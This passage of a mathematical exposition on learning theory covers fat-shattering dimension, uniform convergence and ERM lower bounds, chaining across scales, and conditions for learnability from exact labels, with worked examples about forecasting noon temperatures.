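For the matching lower bound, Alon and colleagues use the earlier class of functions f(x, t) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ·b(t), which adds arbitrary fluctuations b to a binary class H of VC dimension d and has fat_γ = d. Draw t uniformly from [0,1] and independently of x. Whatever the sample, b can be close to 0 at every sampled t and close to 1 elsewhere, or the reverse, so its average can miss its expectation by almost 1 in either direction. The choices of h and b are independent, so their largest errors add up. The largest deviation over the whole class is

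γ + (1 − γ)·(largest deviation over H).

For γ ≤ ½, keeping this below γ + ε requires all averages over H to be accurate to within 2ε.

A suitable H can be built from d fair coins. Each example consists of the number j of a randomly chosen coin and the outcome y of tossing it. For each string a of d bits, H contains the function that equals 1 when y = aⱼ and 0 otherwise, so every function in H has expectation ½. After m examples, each coin has been tossed about m/d times, and the frequency of its more common outcome exceeds ½ by about 0.4·√(d/m) on average. If a lists the more common outcome of every coin, these excesses don't cancel, and the sample mean of its function exceeds ½ by order √(d/m). Making this deviation smaller than ε therefore requires on the order of d/ε² examples. The standard lower bound for binary classes also gives the ln(1/δ) term.

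### What ERM attains

Applying two-sided γ-uniform convergence directly to the losses would give ERM an excess risk of about 2γ, because the basic proof uses the deviation twice. The one-sided proof is better, because it compares ERM's choice with the best function f* in F, which does not depend on the sample. Only sup_f [R(f) − R̂(f)] can then contribute a multiple of γ. By symmetrisation and contraction, its expectation under absolute loss is at most

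2·E[Rad(F)] ≤ γ + 2C√(d/m).

ERM therefore has an excess risk of at most γ + ε with a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Under squared loss, contraction doubles the complexity and the bound becomes 2γ + ε.

For ERM under absolute loss, γ is the best possible constant. Let F contain all measurable functions from [0,1] to (−γ/2, γ/2), draw the inputs uniformly, and let every label be γ/2. (Adding ½ to all values and labels puts them in [0,1].) Any two functions in F differ by less than γ at every input, so fat_γ(F) = 0. The infimum of the risk over F is 0, which functions close to γ/2 approach but none attains. A function that equals γ/2 − η at the sampled inputs and −γ/2 + η everywhere else has empirical risk η, so ERM with tolerance η may choose it. Its loss on a new input is γ − η with probability 1, whereas the constant function 0 has risk γ/2.

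This example shows that ERM cannot give γ/2. Aiyer and colleagues remark in their introduction that learnability follows from uniform convergence by ERM, but their proof uses a different learner.

In the example, the constant 0 belongs to F, so a proper learner could have chosen it. For some other classes, no proper learner gets close to γ/2. Take γ′ slightly below γ and, for each k, a separate block of k² inputs. For every k and every set S of k inputs in the k-th block, let F contain the function that equals γ′/2 on S and −γ′/2 everywhere else. The dimension at scale γ is again 0.

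Choose k much larger than m, pick S at random, draw the inputs uniformly from S, and label them all γ′/2. The function for S has risk 0. A proper learner must output a function that is high on a limited number of inputs. In the k-th block, the learner can include the inputs in its sample, at most m of them, but on average at most one of its other choices falls in S by chance. Its expected risk is therefore at least γ′·(1 − (m + 1)/k), which is close to γ for large k. An improper learner can output the constant 0, which has risk γ′/2.

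### A learner that reaches γ/2

The learner behind the γ/2 guarantee goes back to Bartlett and Long. Given 2n labelled examples and a new input x, it works as follows:

1. Build a cover of F of radius γ/2 + ε on the 2n + 1 inputs, ignoring their labels and their order.
2. Choose the member h of the cover with the smallest average loss on the first n examples.
3. Forecast h(x).

Some member h′ of the cover is within γ/2 + ε of f* at all these inputs, so its average loss exceeds that of f* by at most γ/2 + ε. The cover does not depend on how the examples are split into two halves, so a union bound over random swaps shows that every member's average losses on the two halves nearly agree. Since the average loss of h is no greater than that of h′ on the first half, it is at most slightly greater on the second. The new input is exchangeable with the inputs in the second half, so the expected loss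 of h on it is at most R(f*) + γ/2, plus a few multiples of ε.

Uniform convergence loses γ because a function may be low on the sample and high elsewhere. Here the cover contains functions midway between the high and low values, so they are within about γ/2 of either. The learner is improper because it builds a new cover for each x, so its forecasts for different inputs need not come from a single function in F. It would also be far too slow to use. For d = 3, ε = 0.05 and 1,000 points, Aiyer and colleagues' bound on the cover's size is about 2^18,000.

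### Remaining logarithms

Aiyer and colleagues left open whether the logarithms in their sample size for γ/2-learning can be removed. Aligned covers remove them for the expected excess risk. By chaining, an aligned cover of radius just above γ/2 has Rademacher complexity of order √(d/n). If the learner uses this cover, symmetrisation and contraction show that the largest difference between average losses on the two halves is also of order √(d/n) in expectation. For d ≥ 1, order d/ε² examples therefore give an expected excess risk of at most γ/2 + ε. This argument does not show that order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to achieve the same excess risk with confidence 1−δ.

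The sizes of the covers are also unsettled. Mendelson and Vershynin's theorem bounds the entropy at radius Cγ with a single logarithm, while the best bound at radius γ/2 + ε has ln³(1/ε). Alon and colleagues ask whether one logarithm is enough there too. Approximate completions alone cannot prove this, because some partial classes of VC dimension d need at least (1/η)^{c₀·d·ln(1/η)} functions, where c₀ is a positive constant. Two logarithms would therefore remain even if the number of rounds did not matter. It is also open whether (C/η)^{d·ln(1/η)} functions always suffice for the completions, which would move the unknown constant from the exponent to the base. Improving either bound would not change the order of the sample size for uniform convergence, because chaining already integrates ln³ to a constant.

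## Classes whose dimension grows as the scale shrinks

If we know only a class's dimension d at one scale, no general bound can improve on a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The classes that need this many examples, such as the one built from coins, shatter d points even with a large gap. Many familiar classes shatter large sets only when the gap is small, and small differences between functions change an average only slightly. Alon and colleagues remark that such classes may have better guarantees when we know more about their finer scales.

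Suppose fat_γ(F) ≤ A·γ⁻ᵖ for all γ between 0 and 1, where A and p are positive constants. We call the smallest such p the *growth exponent* of the class. To reach accuracy ε, a single-scale bound uses the dimension at a scale proportional to ε. That dimension can be of order ε⁻ᵖ, which gives a sample size of order ε^−(2+p). Chaining gives a much smaller sample size if we bound the size of each cover using the dimension at that cover's scale.

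### From the growth exponent to the sample size

Dudley's integral with a cutoff at radius α is

Rad(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√m)·∫_α¹ √(ln N(t)) dt.

The covering theorem of Mendelson and Vershynin holds at every radius, so we can replace ln N(t) by K·fat_ct(F)·ln(2/t) throughout the integral. With the assumed growth, this gives

Rad(F) ≤ 4α + (C/√m)·∫_α¹ t^(−p/2)·√(ln(2/t)) dt,

where C depends only on A and p. It remains to choose the best α.

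*If p < 2,* the integral stays finite as α goes to 0, so we take α = 0. Then Rad(F) is of order 1/√m, and the sample size is of order ε⁻². The integral is about 3.1 for p = 1 and grows without bound as p approaches 2.

*If p = 2,* the integral is at most (2/3)·ln^{3/2}(2/α). Setting α = 1/√m makes Rad(F) of order ln^{3/2}(m)/√m, so the sample size is of order ε⁻²·ln³(1/ε).

*If p > 2,* the integral is at most a constant times α^(1−p/2)·√(ln(2/α)), which grows as α shrinks. The two terms of the bound balance when α is of order (ln m/m)^{1/p}, which gives a sample size of order ε⁻ᵖ·ln(1/ε).

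Halving the radius halves the size of the corrections but multiplies the square root of the dimension by 2^{p/2}, so the coarse covers dominate the sum when p < 2 and the finest ones dominate when p > 2. When p = 2, all the covers contribute about equally, and their number contributes a logarithmic factor.

Mendelson and Vershynin also prove a version that doesn't require choosing α. It uses standard normal variables instead of random signs, and the integral starts at a constant multiple of the complexity it bounds.

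Rudelson and Vershynin later showed that the factor ln(2/t) under the integral is unnecessary. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) uses their result to derive the sample size

m ≥ (C/ε²)·( (∫_cε^∞ √(fat_γ(F)) dγ)² + ln(1/δ) ).

This removes one logarithm for p = 2 and does not change the exponents. For fixed δ, the orders are:

| Growth of fat_γ | Single scale | All scales | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
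| γ⁻ᵖ with p < 2 | ε^−(2+p) | ε⁻² | ε⁻² |
| γ⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻²·ln²(1/ε) | ε⁻² |
| γ⁻ᵖ with p > 2 | ε^−(2+p) | ε⁻ᵖ | ε⁻ᵖ |

The lower bound ε⁻² holds because even one function that takes two different values needs that many examples. For p > 2, the lower bound assumes that the dimension actually grows like γ⁻ᵖ, and its proof sharpens the earlier argument with shattered sets.

Suppose that F γ-shatters d points, and draw m < d examples uniformly from them. Let f be high at the sampled points and low at the others, and let g be the reverse. Each sampled point has a frequency p̂ᵢ of at least 1/m, which is more than its probability 1/d, and there f is larger than g by at least γ. Each of the other points has frequency 0, and there f is smaller than g by at least γ. Every term of the following sum is therefore positive:

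(A(f) − E[f]) − (A(g) − E[g]) = Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − 1/d)·(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) ≥ 2γ·(1 − m/d).

So the sample average of f or g differs from its expectation by at least γ·(1 − m/d). With γ = 2ε, uniform convergence to accuracy ε needs at least ½·fat_{2ε}(F) examples, whereas the earlier argument gave a lower bound of only ε·fat_{2ε}(F).

Mendelson identified the change at p = 2 in *Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes* (2002) and called it a phase transition. The older bound of Bartlett and Long does not show the change because its exponent is 2 + p for every p. In the 2003 survey *A Few Notes on Statistical Learning Theory*, Mendelson calls the step from one cover to a union bound "horribly loose" and argues that Rademacher complexity measures the difficulty of learning better than the fat-shattering dimension does. The next three classes let us test this claim, because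 for each we can calculate the dimension exactly and also find the sample size more directly.

### Non-decreasing functions

Suppose the forecaster uses only the dawn temperature, rescaled to [0,1], and considers every forecast that never falls as the dawn temperature rises. These are the non-decreasing functions from [0,1] to [0,1]. Their pseudo-dimension is infinite, and their fat-shattering dimension is

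fat_γ(F) = ⌊1/γ⌋ for 0 < γ ≤ 1.

For the upper bound, suppose F γ-shatters x₁ < … < xₙ with thresholds r₁, …, rₙ. Some function f in F is high at xᵢ and low at xᵢ₊₁. Since f does not decrease,

rᵢ + γ/2 ≤ f(xᵢ) ≤ f(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ rᵢ₊₁ − γ/2,

so each threshold is at least γ above the one before. All values lie in [0,1], so r₁ ≥ γ/2 and rₙ ≤ 1 − γ/2. Together these inequalities give nγ ≤ 1.

For the lower bound, let n = ⌊1/γ⌋ and rᵢ = (i − ½)γ. Let the high value at xᵢ be iγ and the low value be (i − 1)γ. The low value at each point equals the high value at the previous one, so every pattern of high and low values is non-decreasing, and some step function in F takes those values.

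The growth exponent is therefore 1. A single-scale bound gives a sample size of order ε⁻³, while the integral gives ε⁻². We can check this against an inequality for distribution functions. For every f in F,

f(x) = ∫₀¹ 1[f(x) ≥ s] ds,

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For each s, the set where f(x) ≥ s is a ray that extends to the right. The deviation of f is thus an average of deviations for rays, so it is no larger than the largest deviation for a ray. The indicator functions of these rays also belong to F. The largest deviation over F is therefore exactly the largest difference D between the empirical and true distribution functions.

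Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded D in 1956, and in 1990 Pascal Massart found the best constant:

P(D > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

This is Hoeffding's bound for a single function, so 1,060 days are enough for all non-decreasing forecasts at once when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the same as for one forecast fixed in advance.

The table compares this sample size with those from the other two formulas at δ = 0.01. We set all their constants to 1, including those in the scale, and use the fact that the integral of √(1/γ) from 0 to 1 is 2.

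| ε | Single scale, (1/ε + ln(1/δ))/ε² | All scales, (2² + ln(1/δ))/ε² | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,840 | 3,440 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 million | 86,100 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 billion | 8.6 million | 2.65 million |

Only the last column is a guarantee, but the others show how the bounds grow. The ratio between the second and last columns increases from 9 to about 380, while the ratio between the third and last stays near 3.2.

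The last column is also close to the true requirement. According to lecture notes from MIT, D behaves the same way for every continuous distribution, and Kolmogorov calculated the limiting distribution of √m·D in 1933. The probability that √m·D exceeds λ tends to a series whose first term is 2·exp(−2λ²) and whose other terms are tiny at this confidence.

For ERM we need the losses to converge, and Rademacher complexity gives a bound for them too. By the same decomposition into rays, the supremum of Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) over F is at most the highest point that a random walk with steps σᵢ reaches in m steps, counting its start at 0. By the reflection principle, the expected highest point is at most √m, so Rad(F) ≤ 1/√m. Contraction and the one-sided proof for ERM then bound the excess risk under absolute loss by

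(2 + 2·√(ln(2/δ)/2))/√m.

With δ = 0.01, this is at most 0.1 when m ≥ 2,762. The forecaster needs about seven and a half years of records to fit a non-decreasing curve to within five degrees of the best possible expected error.

### Linear functions with bounded weights

Let F contain the functions f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has Euclidean length at most B, on inputs x of length at most R. There can be any number of coordinates, even infinitely many. We will show that

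fat_γ(F) ≤ (2BR/γ)².

Suppose F γ-shatters x₁, …, xₙ. For each choice of signs σ₁, …, σₙ, let w be the weights of a function that is high where σᵢ = +1 and low where σᵢ = −1, and let w′ be the weights for the opposite pattern. Then σᵢ(w − w′)·xᵢ ≥ γ for every i, and adding these inequalities gives

nγ ≤ (w − w′)·Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ ≤ 2B·‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖.

This holds for all choices of signs. If the signs are random, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected value of ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖² is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ nR². Some choice of signs therefore makes ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ at most R√n, so nγ ≤ 2BR√n, which gives the bound.

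Orthogonal inputs of length R reach this bound if there are enough coordinates. With all thresholds at 0, weights of ±γ/(2R) along the directions of n such inputs produce every pattern. The weight vector has length √n·γ/(2R), which is at most B when n ≤ (2BR/γ)². With k coordinates, the dimension is the smaller of k and ⌊(2BR/γ)²⌋.

The growth exponent is thus exactly 2 when the number of coordinates is unlimited. A single-scale bound gives order ε⁻⁴, and the integral over all scales gives ε⁻²·ln²(1/ε). A direct calculation of the Rademacher complexity avoids the logarithm. The largest value of w·u over vectors w of length at most B is B‖u‖, so

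Rad(F) = (B/m)·E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (B/m)·√(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ BR/√m.

The logarithm in the integral comes from adding the largest possible contribution at every scale. In this class, a weight vector that uses its full length B at one scale has no length left for the other scales.

The bounds can be compared numerically by setting BR = ½ and adding ½ to every function, so that the values lie in [0,1]. At scale 0.05 the dimension is 400. With constants of 1, the single-scale formula at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 gives a sample size of about 162,000. The direct bound, combined with symmetrisation and the usual concentration term, gives a guarantee with 2,535 examples.

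The direct bound from Rademacher complexity also improves on the bound from the pseudo-dimension. For clipped linear formulas with ten coefficients of unlimited size, the pseudo-dimension gave a bound of 1.05 million examples for an excess risk of 0.1 under squared loss with δ = 0.05. If BR = ½, the direct bound is 2,225 examples, even with ten thousand coefficients. However, limiting the size of the coefficients restricts the class, so the best function in it may have a higher risk.

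Learning, like uniform convergence, requires on the order of (BR/ε)² examples. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) shows this for absolute loss when some function in the class fits the labels exactly. In a version of its example, the inputs are uniform over 2m orthogonal vectors of length R, and each label is BR/√(2m) with a random sign. Some weight vector of length B fits all the labels. A sample of m examples misses at least m of the inputs and gives no information about the signs of their labels, so any forecast there has an expected loss of at least BR/√(2m). The learner's expected risk is therefore at least BR/√(8m).

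The averages converge at the rate 1/√m, but the class lies just outside the range of a stronger result, the *uniform central limit theorem*. In this theorem, the deviations of all functions, multiplied by √m, jointly approach a Gaussian process, uniformly over distributions. Mendelson and Vershynin prove this for classes whose dimension grows slightly more slowly than γ⁻². In *The shattering dimension of sets of linear functionals*, Mendelson and Schechtman (2004) note that it fails for linear functions with bounded weights in infinitely many coordinates.

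They also determine how the dimension depends on the way we measure length. Let p > 2, replace the length of w by (Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ)^{1/p}, and measure x in the same way with exponent p/(p − 1). The class now admits longer weight vectors but fewer inputs, and its dimension grows like (2BR/γ)ᵖ. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) bounds the Rademacher complexity of such classes directly, and here its bound implies

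Rad(F) ≤ BR·m^{−1/p}.

This agrees with the general bound for p > 2, again without a logarithm. For p = 3, halving ε multiplies the sample size by 8. As p grows without limit, the constraint becomes |wⱼ| ≤ B for each weight. The class then shatters any number of coordinate vectors at scale 2BR, so uniform convergence fails when there are infinitely many coordinates.

### Lipschitz functions on a cube

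Now suppose the forecaster has k measurements, each rescaled to [0,1], and assumes only that similar mornings lead to similar noon temperatures. Let F contain all functions from the cube [0,1]ᵏ to [0,1] that satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the largest difference in any one measurement. With L = 1, changing every measurement by at most a tenth of its range changes the forecast by at most five degrees.

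This class γ-shatters a set exactly when all its points are at least γ/L apart. If F γ-shatters two points x and y with thresholds r and s, some function in F is high at x and low at y, so it falls by at least r − s + γ from x to y. Another is low at x and high at y, so it rises by at least s − r + γ. At least one of these two amounts is γ or more, and no function in F can change by more than L‖x − y‖ between the points, so L‖x − y‖ ≥ γ.

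Conversely, take points that are at least γ/L apart and assign each the value ½ + γ/2 or ½ − γ/2. These values never change faster than L allows. A formula of McShane, which Lange and colleagues use in their proofs, extends them to the whole cube:

f(x) = minᵢ ( f(xᵢ) + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ ).

Each term is L-Lipschitz in x, so the minimum is too, and clipping it to [0,1] preserves this.

The dimension is therefore the largest number of points in the cube that are at least γ/L apart. A grid with ⌊L/γ⌋ + 1 evenly spaced values in each direction has this spacing. No set can have more points, because we can divide the cube into the same number of cells with sides shorter than γ/L, and each cell can contain only one of the points. Hence

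fat_γ(F) = (⌊L/γ⌋ + 1)ᵏ for 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The growth exponent equals the number of measurements. One measurement gives a sample size of order ε⁻², two give the same with a logarithmic factor, and k ≥ 3 give ε⁻ᵏ. For L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound is half the dimension at scale 0.1:

| k | Dimension at scale 0.1 | Lower bound on the sample size | Growth, all scales | Growth, single scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
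| 1 | 11 | 6 | ε⁻² | ε⁻³ |
| 2 | 121 | 61 | ε⁻²·ln²(1/ε) | ε⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1,331 | 666 | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 161,051 | 80,526 | ε⁻⁵ | ε⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | ε⁻¹⁰ | ε⁻¹² |

For k ≤ 2 the table's lower bound is uninformative, because a single function that behaves like a fair coin toss already requires about 660 examples at δ = 0.01. With ten measurements, the forecaster would need more than 35 million years of records for uniform convergence. Using all scales removes a factor of ε⁻² from the single-scale bound, but this helps little when ε⁻¹⁰ remains.

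The number of examples needed grows exponentially in k for any learner, even without noise. Suppose F shatters d points with the values ½ ± γ/2, the pattern is picked at random, and inputs are drawn uniformly from these points. At an input outside the sample, any forecast has an expected absolute loss of at least γ/2. Fewer than d/2 examples leave more than half the points unseen, so the expected risk is above γ/4, although some function in F has risk 0. For an expected risk of at most 0.05, the relevant scale is γ = 0.2, where the dimension is 6ᵏ. With ten measurements, any learner therefore needs at least 30 million days of data, or about 83,000 years.

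These lower bounds rely on a distribution that spreads its probability over a grid in all k directions. A bound for a particular distribution can be far smaller. Lange and colleagues study functions on k-dimensional space that are 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, with independent standard normal inputs. They show that (k + 1)^poly(1/ε) examples are enough to learn these functions, where poly(1/ε) is a polynomial in 1/ε. For a fixed accuracy, this number grows only polynomially with k. Under this distribution, the values of a 1-Lipschitz function have a variance of at most 1 for every k, even though two random inputs are typically about √(2k) apart. The function therefore varies much less than its Lipschitz constant allows.

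## Learning without uniform convergence, and learners other than ERM

Every learner needs many examples to learn Lipschitz functions on a cube, even when the labels are exact. Some other classes with a large fat-shattering dimension can be learned from one example, because a single exact label identifies the target function, but this no longer works when the labels are noisy.

### Why noise makes a finite dimension necessary

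Bartlett and colleagues proved that learning from noisy values requires a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. Their learner receives f(x) plus random noise, for an unknown f in F, and must get close to f itself in mean absolute distance. Their proof uses the idea that noise hides the effect of rounding, so a noisy real number carries only limited information.

Suppose F γ-shatters d points. The inputs are drawn uniformly from these points, the target is f_E for a random subset E, and noise uniform on [−σ, σ] is added to each value. If the labels could take only k values, our earlier counting argument would apply. A learner could make at most kᵐ different guesses at E, and each guess would have fewer than d/4 errors for at most a fraction 2^{−0.188d} of the subsets.

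To get a finite k, compare this with a second experiment, which rounds f_E(x) to the nearest multiple of β before adding the noise. Rounding shifts the distribution of a label by at most β/2, and two uniform distributions of width 2σ that are β/2 apart differ on a fraction β/(4σ) of their probability. Over m labels, the probability of any event therefore changes by at most mβ/(4σ). With β = σ/(25m), that is 1%. In the second experiment, once we fix the inputs and the noise, each label has only k = 25m/σ + 1 possible values. The learner's probability of making fewer than d/4 errors in the real experiment, averaged over E, is then at most

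0.01 + (25m/σ + 1)ᵐ · 2^{−0.188d}.

Each wrong guess is off by at least γ/2, so d/4 wrong guesses put the learner at least γ/8 away from f_E on average. With d = 1,000, noise of up to five degrees either way (σ = 0.1) and 15 examples, the bound is about 1.1%. Reducing σ to one millionth only lowers the number of examples the bound rules out from 15 to 6. If the dimension is infinite, we can make d as large as we like for any m and σ, so no sample size is enough.

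This works only if the noise is spread out. If the noise could only be +σ or −σ, each label would leave just two possible values of f(x), and either could still carry unlimited information.

When the labels are 0 or 1 and f(x) is the probability of a 1, the noise also increases the number of samples needed for each shattered point. In *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts*, Hans Simon proved a lower bound of order (d − 1)/(εγ²) for estimating that probability to within γ except on a fraction ε of inputs, where d is a dimension closely related to fat-shattering. If d points share a probability of ε, each appears about once in d/ε draws, and it takes about 1/γ² labels at a point to distinguish two values of f(x) that differ by γ. For non-decreasing functions, d is of order 1/γ, so the bound is of order 1/(εγ³), and Simon showed that this is tight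 up to a logarithmic factor.

### One exact label can be enough

We saw earlier that functions can encode their own identity in their values. Bartlett and colleagues gave the original example. To make the code explicit, let c(E) be the sum of 2⁻ˣ over the members x of a finite set E of positive integers, and let

f_E(x) = ½·1[x ∈ E] + ¼·c(E).

For E = {1, 3}, c(E) is 0.625, so the function is 0.65625 at 1 and 3 and 0.15625 everywhere else. A learner that sees the label 0.65625 subtracts ½ and multiplies by 4 to get 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. The ones are in the first and third places, so E = {1, 3}. The function's other label, 0.15625, also identifies E. After one example, only the target has empirical risk 0, so ERM returns it.

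Averages over this class still do not converge uniformly, because the class shatters every finite set of integers. Average losses do not converge uniformly either. If the target is the zero function f_∅, the loss of f_E equals f_E, so some functions have an empirical risk far below their true risk. But ERM never chooses them, because their empirical risk is still positive.

This success depends on exact minimisation. Suppose ERM may return any function whose empirical risk is within τ of the minimum. Choose K so large that 2⁻ᴷ < τ, and draw x uniformly from the N integers after K, with N much larger than m. Let the target be f_∅, and let E be the set of integers in this range that are missing from the sample. The empirical risk of f_E is below 2⁻ᴷ/4, so ERM may return it, although its risk is at least ½·(1 − m/N). For any fixed τ > 0, this can happen at every sample size. Double-precision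 arithmetic, which keeps 53 binary digits, cannot distinguish the codes of {1} and {1, 60}.

*From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) shows that a class learned by decoding can also stop being learnable from exact labels when we take random averages or exchange the roles of inputs and functions. Taking averages does preserve agnostic learnability.

We can check both failures directly for the functions f_E. For any finite set B of integers above 1, we average f_B and f_{B∪{1}}, giving the second weight 1 − 2c(B), so that the average code is always ½. On the integers above 1, the averaged function is 5/8 on B and 1/8 elsewhere, so the only information in a label is whether x belongs to B. In the dual class, the input is the set E and the unknown is the integer x. The learner can calculate c(E) from the input, so the only new information in a label is whether x belongs to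 E. Both problems therefore reduce to learning a binary class of infinite VC dimension, which no learner can do.

### Which dimension governs learning from exact labels

Simon's *Bounds on the number of examples needed for learning functions* (1997) derives lower bounds from such binary problems inside real-valued classes, using what he calls a "hard binary-valued subproblem". The *scaled Natarajan dimension* at scale γ is the largest n for which there are n points, with two values at least γ apart at each, such that the class contains a function for each of the 2ⁿ ways to pick one value per point. If the target is chosen at random from these functions, labels at some points give no information about the others, so the dimension must be finite at every scale for learning to be possible. Simon showed with non-decreasing and piecewise-smooth functions that the lower bounds cannot in general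 be improved by more than a logarithmic factor, but he did not find a condition that is also sufficient.

Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, found one such condition for ERM and another for the best possible learner. They measure error as the probability that a forecast misses the label by more than γ. If this probability is at most ε, the expected absolute loss is at most γ + ε.

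The *graph dimension* of a class at scale γ is the largest number of points for which there are reference values such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class differs from the reference values by more than γ at every point in the subset and equals them at the other points. Every version of ERM learns the class from exact labels if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale.

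The graph dimension d must be finite for ERM to be guaranteed to learn. If the labels are the reference values, a function that is exactly right on the sample may be wrong by more than γ at every other shattered point, and ERM may return it. To show that finite d is enough, Attias and colleagues record where each function is exactly right and where it misses by more than γ, leaving the remaining points undefined. They then complete these partial functions, as in the covering argument for uniform convergence. Suppose a function makes no large misses on one half of 2m examples but at least εm/2 on the other half. Randomly swapping examples between the halves keeps all these misses in the same half with probability at most 2^{−εm/2}. The exponent contains ε rather than ε², so the sample size is of order d/ε up to logarithms.

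Different versions of ERM can perform very differently on the same class. For each finite set A of positive integers, let h_A equal a number between ½ and 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, with a different number for each A, so a nonzero label identifies the target. If all the labels are 0, one version of ERM returns the zero function h_∅, whose risk is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ once m ≥ (1/ε)·ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 93 examples. Another version returns h_A for a large set A of unseen integers, and it can fail at every sample size.

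The best learner need not use ERM. Attias and colleagues describe it with the *one-inclusion graph*. Given n points, each vertex of the graph is a list of the values that some function in the class takes at those points. For each position i, an edge joins all the lists that agree everywhere except possibly at i. If the i-th point is the new input and the other points are the sample, the lists in the edge give exactly the labels still possible for the new input. The learner predicts by choosing one list from each edge.

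A target's *out-degree* is the number of positions at which the forecast misses the true value by more than γ. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n points, so if every out-degree is at most M, the probability of a miss of more than γ is at most M/n. The *one-inclusion-graph (OIG) dimension* is the largest n for which some n points have a finite part of the graph where every choice of forecasts gives some target an out-degree above n/3.

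Attias and colleagues proved that a class is learnable from exact labels if and only if its OIG dimension D_γ is finite at every scale γ. The required sample size is at least of order D_{2γ}/ε and at most of order

(1/ε)·( D_γ·ln²(D_γ/ε) + ln(1/δ) ).

The upper bound comes from a learner that trains many predictors on reweighted data, each making large errors at most a third of the time, and outputs their weighted median. This median depends on only a small part of the sample, so good performance on the whole sample carries over to new inputs.

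The two encoding classes show how far apart the dimensions can be. At scale ¼:

| Dimension | If finite at every scale | Functions f_E | Functions h_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat-shattering | Averages converge uniformly | ∞ | ∞ |
| Graph | Every ERM learns from exact labels | 1 | ∞ |
| OIG | Some learner learns from exact labels | 1 | 2 |
| Scaled Natarajan | Necessary for learning, not known to be sufficient | 1 | 1 |

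For f_E, the OIG dimension is 1 because any label identifies the function, so with two or more points each edge contains a single list. For h_A, we predict 0 whenever 0 is possible. Large errors then occur only on lists with exactly one nonzero value, which have out-degree 1.

The OIG dimension is hard to calculate because its definition involves all possible forecasts. Attias and colleagues conjecture that a simpler dimension also characterises learnability. This dimension replaces Simon's two values per point with a finite set of lists. For each list and each position, the set must contain another list that differs from it only at that position, and by more than γ. They proved that learnability requires this dimension to be finite at every scale, but not that finiteness is enough.

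### Combining several runs of ERM

In *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026) improve on a single run of ERM by running it on three independent samples of size m and predicting the median of the three outputs. If the class has graph dimension d, the probability that the median is off by more than γ is, on average, at most of order d/m, with no logarithmic factor.

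The median misses by that much only if at least two of the three runs do, so if one run misses at x with probability p(x), the median misses there with probability at most 3p(x)². Inputs where p(x) is about 2⁻ⁱ have total probability at most of order i²·2ⁱ·d/m. They contribute at most order i²·d/m to the error of a single run, but only i²·2⁻ⁱ·d/m to that of the median, which sums over i to at most order d/m. The median helps because the three runs usually miss on different parts of the input space.

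For some classes, every proper learner, meaning one that outputs a function from the class, needs a sample of order (d/ε)·ln(1/ε), so the median is better than any of them. But more runs of ERM cannot improve the order d/ε in the worst case if the final forecast at each input is one of the runs' forecasts there. Every run trains on part of the same sample, so a badly chosen ERM can be wrong in every run at an input the sample lacks.

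For some classes, combining functions does not work at all. Take the blocks of k² inputs from our earlier example for proper learners. For each set A of k inputs in a block, the class includes a function that is 0 on A and equals a constant above γ everywhere else, with a different constant for each function. Let the target be one of these functions, and draw the inputs uniformly from its set A, so every label is 0. When k is large enough, any finite number of functions chosen from the class are 0 on only a small part of the block. The chosen functions are all above γ at nearly all the unseen inputs in A, and so is their mean, their median or any other value between the smallest and the largest. Høgsgaard and colleagues conclude that a method that combines functions in this way can miss by more than γ with probability arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the sample size. Forecasting 0 until a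 nonzero label appears needs only the 93 examples calculated above.

*Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) proves a related computational limit. Some classes have a constant OIG dimension at all scales, yet a learner that can access them only through an ERM routine may fail to learn them.

### Forecasting from many thresholds

Bartlett and Long's prediction algorithm also works with exact labels and does not use ERM. Its prediction of f(x) is the fraction of grid thresholds that its binary learners place below f(x). Its error bound after m − 1 examples is V_γ(F)/m + γ/2, and the proof is short.

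At a fixed threshold, the binary problem has VC dimension at most V_γ(F) if we ignore functions whose values are within γ/2 of the threshold. For a binary class with VC dimension V, we can choose forecasts so that the one-inclusion graph has out-degree at most V, so the binary learner is wrong with probability at most V_γ(F)/m. Averaged over the grid, wrong decisions at thresholds more than γ/2 from f(x) add at most V_γ(F)/m to the expected error. Closer thresholds have no guarantee, but wrong decisions just below f(x) lower the forecast and those just above it raise the forecast, so their net effect is at most γ/2. The grid adds a rounding error, which we can make as small as we like.

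For non-decreasing functions, V_γ is 1 at every scale, so we can let γ tend to 0, and the bound becomes 1/m. If the noon temperature is exactly a non-decreasing function of the dawn temperature, 19 days of records give an expected error of at most 0.05, or two and a half degrees. For arbitrary labels, our guarantee for ERM required 2,762 days to come within 0.1 of the best possible error. The V_γ bound is useless for the functions f_E, however, because their common-threshold dimension is infinite at scale ¼.

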